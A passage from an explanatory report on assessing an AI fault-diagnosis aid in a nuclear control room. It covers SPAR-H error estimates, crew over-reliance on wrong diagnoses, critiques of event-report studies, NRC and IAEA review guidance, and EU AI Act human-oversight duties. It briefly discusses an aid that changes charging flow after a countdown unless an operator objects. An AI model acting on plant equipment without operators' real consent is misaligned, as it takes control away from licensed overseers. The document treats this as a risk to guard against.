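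0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04

A good interface halves this to 0.02. A misleading one multiplies it by 50, which gives 2, and no probability can exceed 1. SPAR-H therefore has a correction for cases with three or more adverse factors:

error probability = N × C ÷ [N × (C − 1) + 1]

Here N is the starting value of 0.01 and C is the product of all the multipliers. With a misleading interface, C is 2 × 2 × 50 = 200, so the result is 2 ÷ 2.99, or about 0.67.

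| Interface | Estimated chance of misdiagnosis |
|---|---|
| Good | 0.02 |
| Nominal | 0.04 |
| Poor | 0.29 |
| Missing or misleading | 0.67 |

The correction can produce the odd result that a calm crew is rated more likely to fail than a stressed one. If the crew is calm, only complexity and the misleading interface are adverse, so the correction does not apply. The estimated probability of failure is then 0.01 × 2 × 50 = 1, compared with two in three for the stressed crew.

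### How much the estimate depends on judgement

An aid could count as a good interface when it is right and a misleading one when it is wrong. If it is right 94 per cent of the time, the average is:

0.94 × 0.02 + 0.06 × 0.67 = 0.059

This is worse than the 0.04 for a crew with no aid. On these figures, the aid would have to be right about 97 per cent of the time for a crew using it to do as well as one without it.

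Boring and Blackman, two Idaho National Laboratory researchers, traced the multipliers to older sources, including a 1983 handbook of human error rates. Because the multipliers weren't based on AI tools, the calculation shows how sensitive the estimate is to a misleading display, but not how much an aid would help or harm a real crew.

The definitions do not fit an AI aid well either. Whaley and colleagues define a misleading interface mainly as one with missing, inaccurate or faulty instruments. In the running example, level sensor A is faulty whether or not the plant has an aid. An analyst who rates the interface as misleading for that reason gets 0.67 without any AI, and has no higher rating to use when the aid repeats the false reading. Another analyst might note that sensors B and C are healthy, rate the interface as poor and get 0.29.

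The analyst also has to choose one rating for the whole interface, even if the alarms are clear and the aid's explanation is confusing. None of the eight factors covers how much the crew trusts the software. Whaley and colleagues do list overconfidence under fitness for duty, but they mean operators' confidence in their own abilities.

They also warn against counting one influence twice. If the crew is stressed and confused only because the display is misleading, the analyst should count only the display, which gives 0.01 × 50 = 0.5.

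Available time changes the result most. The examples above use the nominal rating, but the invented crew has 2 hours 35 minutes before an automatic shutdown and needs about an hour to get the chemists' samples. Under the guidance, time is "expansive" when the spare time exceeds the time required, as it does here. That rating multiplies the result by 0.01 before the correction, so the estimated error probability with a misleading interface falls from 0.67 to 0.02.

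This credit is hard to justify for a crew with a persuasive AI aid. Extra hours help only if someone is still looking for other causes. A crew that accepts "tube leak" in the first minute may spend the remaining time following the wrong procedure. Before claiming the lower figure, the analyst should have simulator evidence that crews use the time to question the aid.

### Can existing methods handle AI?

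Bye thinks analysts can probably still use most modern methods for estimating human error when a control room includes AI, because those methods start from the person. He accepts that digital equipment and automation can introduce new kinds of failure, which the analysis must include. But he doubts that AI adds any beyond those of other automation, because the person's role in relation to the technology matters, not how engineers built it.

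This argument is convincing for much of what an operator does. A crew that sees a false diagnosis of a tube leak has to check the same instruments whether the diagnosis came from a neural network or from rules written by engineers. Time pressure, training and display quality also affect the crew the same way in both cases.

The argument is weaker when the crew and the aid rely on the same faulty sensor. In that case, an analyst who multiplies the aid's error rate by the crew's ordinary error rate will greatly underestimate the chance that both are wrong.

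SPAR-H adjusts for dependence between one human error and the next, for example when the same crew makes two decisions close together. The table below applies those formulas to a wrong diagnosis by the aid followed by the crew's failure to catch it, a use the method does not provide for. P, the crew's ordinary error probability, is 0.04, and the aid is wrong in 6 per cent of cases.

| Dependence on the aid | Formula | Chance the crew misses the error | Chance of both errors |
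|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | 4% | 0.24% |
| Low | (1 + 19P) ÷ 20 | 8.8% | 0.53% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P) ÷ 7 | 18% | 1.1% |
| High | (1 + P) ÷ 2 | 52% | 3.1% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 6% |

The value in the last row is 25 times the value in the first. High dependence seems reasonable for a crew that reads only sensor A, and low dependence for one that waits for the chemists, but no published data show which row fits a real crew. Measuring the over-reliance rate in a simulator would help the designer choose a row.

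The software's errors can also depend on the crew's actions. An operator who adds water in response to a false leak raises the charging flow, and the aid may treat the higher flow as further evidence of a leak. A conventional analysis that lists each error once, in order, could miss this feedback loop.

So Bye is right that a plant does not need an entirely new method, but it does need new data and an explicit treatment of shared errors. The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, separately estimates the probability of failures in detection, understanding, decision-making, action and teamwork, so an analyst can more easily record that a crew noticed the alarm but misunderstood the cause. It does not provide an estimate of how often an AI explanation will cause that misunderstanding.

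The established methods are not interchangeable either. In the 2000s, the NRC compared several of them with its own good practices and found that they differed in scope, underlying knowledge and sources of data. A plant should therefore explain why it chose a particular method and whether another would change the conclusion.

Maintenance can leave behind latent failures, which analysts call type A failures. Bye reports that many debate whether these will become more dominant. They could if engineers who use AI to design a plant build in false assumptions that operators discover only when something goes wrong. An analysis limited to the crew's use of the aid would miss these errors.

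### Interface risk in Chinese event reports

Event reports could supply some of the missing data, since they describe what happened in real plants. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, analysed 59 reports from Chinese plants between 2021 and 2025. They argue that older methods wrongly treat interfaces and procedures as separate influences. A correct procedure can still fail if the screen shows the plant in terms the procedure does not use.

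In one event, an operator thought the symbol "O" beside an isolation valve meant closed, but it meant open. In another, a newly assigned operator pressed the wrong control among tightly packed, similar buttons. In a third, a procedure used an outdated equipment name, and the operator then had to search among cabinets that looked alike.

Two analysts coded each report for procedural deviations and interface problems. The abstract states that interface problems "more than" double the likelihood of a procedural deviation, but the data do not support such a strong claim:

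| | Events | With a procedural deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Interface problem | 22 | 19 (86%) |
| No interface problem | 37 | 27 (73%) |

The likelihood rose from 73 to 86 per cent, an odds ratio of 2.35. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so doubling them does not double the likelihood. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.57 to 9.68 and the p value is 0.24, so the data are also compatible with no effect or a reduction. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that the result is not significant.

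The abstract also gives the share of all events involving interface problems as 42.6 per cent, but that is the share among the less serious B-class events. The share among all 59 events is 37.3 per cent. The paper reports another odds ratio, of about 16, from comparing events that had both interface and procedural problems with events that had only procedural ones. Both groups contain procedural deviations by definition, so the comparison cannot show what makes deviations more likely.

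Xiao and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to identify which events involved procedural deviations. It was right 68 per cent of the time, but would have been right 78 per cent of the time if it had simply said that every event involved one. The year of the event contributed more to the model than all the interface problems combined.

Six graduate students then checked plant readings on a simulator with confusing names and layouts. They made 22 errors in 518 checks (4.25 per cent), and six of the errors involved mixing up similar names or codes. The experiment had no comparison using clear names and layouts, so it cannot show how many errors the confusing ones caused.

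SPAR-H can already represent some of the problem. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to record a mismatch between procedure and equipment under the procedures factor. The method multiplies its factors, so a poor procedure and a poor interface together give a much higher estimate than either alone. Xiao and colleagues add a list of faults to look for. The designer of the diagnosis aid should check that every valve, sensor and plant state has the same name on the aid's screen, on the boards and in the procedure.

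### Situation awareness in event reports

Chen and colleagues based their situation awareness model on 212 Chinese reports dating from 2007 to 2021, all of which mention errors of perception or comprehension. Five experts rated 11 influences on each event, including training, stress, interface quality and automation, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

A factor left out of a report scored 0, which ranks below "very poor" on this scale. Unless the researchers removed those zeros before calculating correlations, some of the links between factors may only reflect what the report writers chose to mention.

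The resulting model is a dynamic Bayesian network, which updates the probability of each state as an event unfolds. Many of its probabilities come from expert judgement, but it models changes in stress and attention over time using sweat and pupil measurements from a simulator experiment. In that experiment, 41 people, 33 of them licensed operators, worked in teams of two or three on a simulated steam generator tube rupture lasting about 25 minutes.

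The model estimated that the chance of operators having adequate awareness fell from 0.778 to 0.762 during the event. Scores from the SAGAT pauses were within about 2 per cent of the model's estimates. But those scores hardly changed, ranging from 0.778 to 0.791, so a fixed guess of 0.77 would have been almost as accurate. The agreement is therefore poor evidence that the model could warn a crew when its awareness was declining. The paper also lists SAGAT scores at four points, although it describes only two pauses.

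When the researchers assumed that awareness had failed, the main factors in the model were poor training and stress. Interface quality and automation had much smaller effects. Xiao and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that interface design is becoming the main limit on reliability, although Xingyu Xiao worked on both papers. The two teams selected different events and measured different things, and neither ranking is strong enough evidence for deciding where a plant should spend its money.

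Analysts also cannot calculate an error probability from event reports alone, because they need to know how many times crews performed a task as well as how many times crews failed. These papers count reported failures but not how often crews read the same display correctly. Their findings can help analysts choose faults to test but cannot replace the 0.01 error probability in SPAR-H, and neither paper covers an AI aid.

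### The human factors review

In the United States, the NRC's main guide for reviewing human factors work is NUREG-0711, last revised in 2012. It divides the work into 12 elements:

| Phase | Elements |
|---|---|
| Planning and analysis | Programme management; operating experience; function analysis and allocation; task analysis; staffing and qualifications; important human actions |
| Design | Human-system interface; procedures; training |
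| Checking | Verification and validation |
| Use | Design implementation; monitoring of human performance |

The element on important human actions connects the review with the risk assessment. If the risk model shows that safety depends heavily on operators recognising a tube leak, the designer has to give that task particular attention in the interface, procedures, training and tests. If the designer then changes the interface, the analysts should recalculate the probability that operators will miss the leak.

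Reviewers check the design in two ways before crews test it. They compare the displays and controls with the task analysis to find anything the operator needs to see or do but cannot. They also check the design against NUREG-0700, the NRC's interface guidelines, which cover topics such as labels, alarms, colours, computerised procedures and automation. The current version dates from 2020.

An aid with legible text, consistent colours and a diagnosis in the right place on the screen could pass both checks and still be dangerous, because the diagnosis could be wrong. NUREG-0700 helps the reviewer judge whether operators can read and use the display, so the designer needs separate evidence that the information it shows is correct.

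In the next step, integrated system validation, crews work with the final interface, procedures and staffing in a realistic simulator, and evaluators check whether performance meets requirements set in advance. The evaluators use some measures to decide whether the design passes and others, such as workload, to help explain the result. The designer has to fix any problem that affects safety, or justify leaving it, and may need to repeat part of the test.

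Integrated validation of an AI aid should test the crew using the actual version of the software, with its real delays and mistakes. It is not enough to test the model on recorded data without the crew, or to test the crew with perfect advice.

The closest equivalent outside the United States is the International Atomic Energy Agency's SSG-51, *Human Factors Engineering in the Design of Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which also covers analysis, design, validation and monitoring in use. Its recommendations bind a plant only if the national regulator adopts them, but a designer who plans to sell an aid in several countries could use the guide as a common starting point.

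In *Development of an Assessment Methodology*, which covers advanced automation at nuclear plants, Kovesdi, Spielman and colleagues (2021) identify three barriers to modernising plants: perceived licensing risk, doubt about the financial return, and a lack of guidance on digital changes to power generation systems. Their method has plants match the amount of human factors work to the size of each project, so a minor change needs less effort than a new control room.

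### Regulators' positions on AI

The NRC's AI strategic plan, NUREG-2261, covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027. Its five goals are for the agency to prepare to make decisions about AI, organise its reviews, work with partners, train staff and try AI in its own work. The plan doesn't set an error rate that a control room aid must meet or a test it must pass.

It does include a provisional scale of AI autonomy. At the lower levels, AI assists or adds to human decisions. At the third level, the machine decides under human supervision, and at the fourth it acts without human intervention. An aid that ranks causes would be at one of the lower levels. An aid that starts a procedure after a countdown would be closer to the third level, and its designer should expect harder questions.

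An existing US plant would first evaluate the aid under 10 CFR 50.59, the rule that determines when a plant needs NRC approval for a change. The plant needs approval if, for example, the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions. If the change does not need approval, the plant still needs to do human factors work, but it makes and records the judgement itself, and NRC inspectors may examine it later.

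Part 53, the rule for advanced reactors, would not apply to the invented plant. Developers of new reactors can choose Part 53 instead of the older rules. In the version proposed in October 2024, the NRC asked applicants for a function allocation, a staffing plan and a concept of operations, which describes how people and automation will run the plant. An AI aid would have to be consistent with all three.

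Regulators in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications in September 2024. The regulators recommend using existing safety and security engineering where it applies, considering how people and organisations will work with the AI, and managing the software throughout its life. The principles are not a licence or a binding standard, and each country still applies its own rules.

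The NEA, an intergovernmental agency for nuclear energy, has tried a different approach with RegLab, a regulatory sandbox in which regulators and developers work through a new technology before anyone applies for approval. The final report on the first exercise came out in 2026. Bye cites it as a sign that regulators are now willing to discuss uses of AI that few in the industry would have mentioned a few years ago. Such an exercise can reveal missing evidence early, but taking part does not mean that a regulator has accepted the tool.

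### What "human oversight" means in law

The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit legal duty. Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems and requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. As far as appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
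- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

For the diagnosis aid, this would mean showing its limits and the readings behind each answer, and letting any operator set it aside. But the article contains no pass mark. A warning about automation bias might make operators aware of the problem without helping them catch wrong diagnoses. Bye asks when human oversight can be considered fulfilled, and the article leaves that largely to standards, regulators and courts. If crews rarely accepted wrong diagnoses in tests, that would be stronger evidence of oversight than a stop button nobody has used.

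Whether the duty applies in a plant's control room depends on what the tool does. The Act as adopted in 2024 classes AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in supplying electricity. A safety component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails. The Act does not exempt civil nuclear plants as a group.

AI that shut down a reactor or controlled its emergency cooling would very probably qualify, while software that helps an engineer find old reports probably would not. The diagnosis aid is a less clear case because it operates no equipment but could lead a crew to take the wrong action. Calling the aid "advisory" would not be enough to settle the question, and the supplier would need legal advice on the aid's exact purpose. Even if the Act did not apply, the national nuclear regulator could still require human oversight.

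The EU has postponed these high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026), reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes electricity supply, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover now apply from 2 August 2028.

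US nuclear law has no equivalent article on AI, but it already assigns control of the reactor to people. Under 10 CFR 50.54, only licensed operators may manipulate the reactor's controls, with limited exceptions, such as supervised trainees. Other equipment that can affect the reactor's power may be operated only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls.

A design that changes the charging flow unless someone objects within a minute might raise this issue, because the added water can change the concentration of boron, which absorbs neutrons and so affects the reactor's power. The plant would have to explain why an operator who missed the countdown should count as having consented. An aid that only names a fault does not raise this issue.

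### Evidence for the reviewer

No regulator has published a standard checklist for an AI diagnosis aid. The existing reviews and the risks of this particular tool suggest that a plant should prepare at least the following:

| Evidence | What a reviewer would look for |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Which plant states and faults the aid covers, who may act on its advice, and what it must never be used for |
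| Division of work | Why each task belongs to the crew or the software, and who has the final decision |
| Training data | How many examples came from real plants, and which faults are missing |
| Error rates | Results for each fault, including faults that resemble one another, with the uncertainty in each figure |
| Shared information | Every sensor that both the aid and the crew rely on, and the independent check if it fails |
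| Human error estimate | The reasons for each rating, and results with the aid, without it and with different degrees of dependence |
| Interface check | Compliance with the guidelines, and names that match the boards and procedures |
| Crew validation | Performance with right, wrong and missing diagnoses, against criteria set beforehand |
| Loss of the aid | Proof that the planned crew can do every required task in time without it |
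| Cybersecurity | Who can change the software or its data, and how the plant would detect tampering |
| Monitoring | How the plant will record errors and what error rate would make it withdraw the aid |

The reviewer also needs to know what happens when the developer updates the model. Under NUREG-0711, the installed design should match the validated one, but a developer can retrain a model without changing anything on the screen. The new version may be more accurate overall but start to confuse a sensor fault with a leak.

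The plant should therefore install a fixed version and prevent it from learning during operation. Before each update, the developer would repeat the same test cases and compare the errors for each fault. Correcting a spelling mistake would not require another crew test, but if the update changed which faults the aid confuses, how confident it appears or what it advises operators to do, the plant would have to repeat the relevant simulator runs and revise the human error estimate before using the update.
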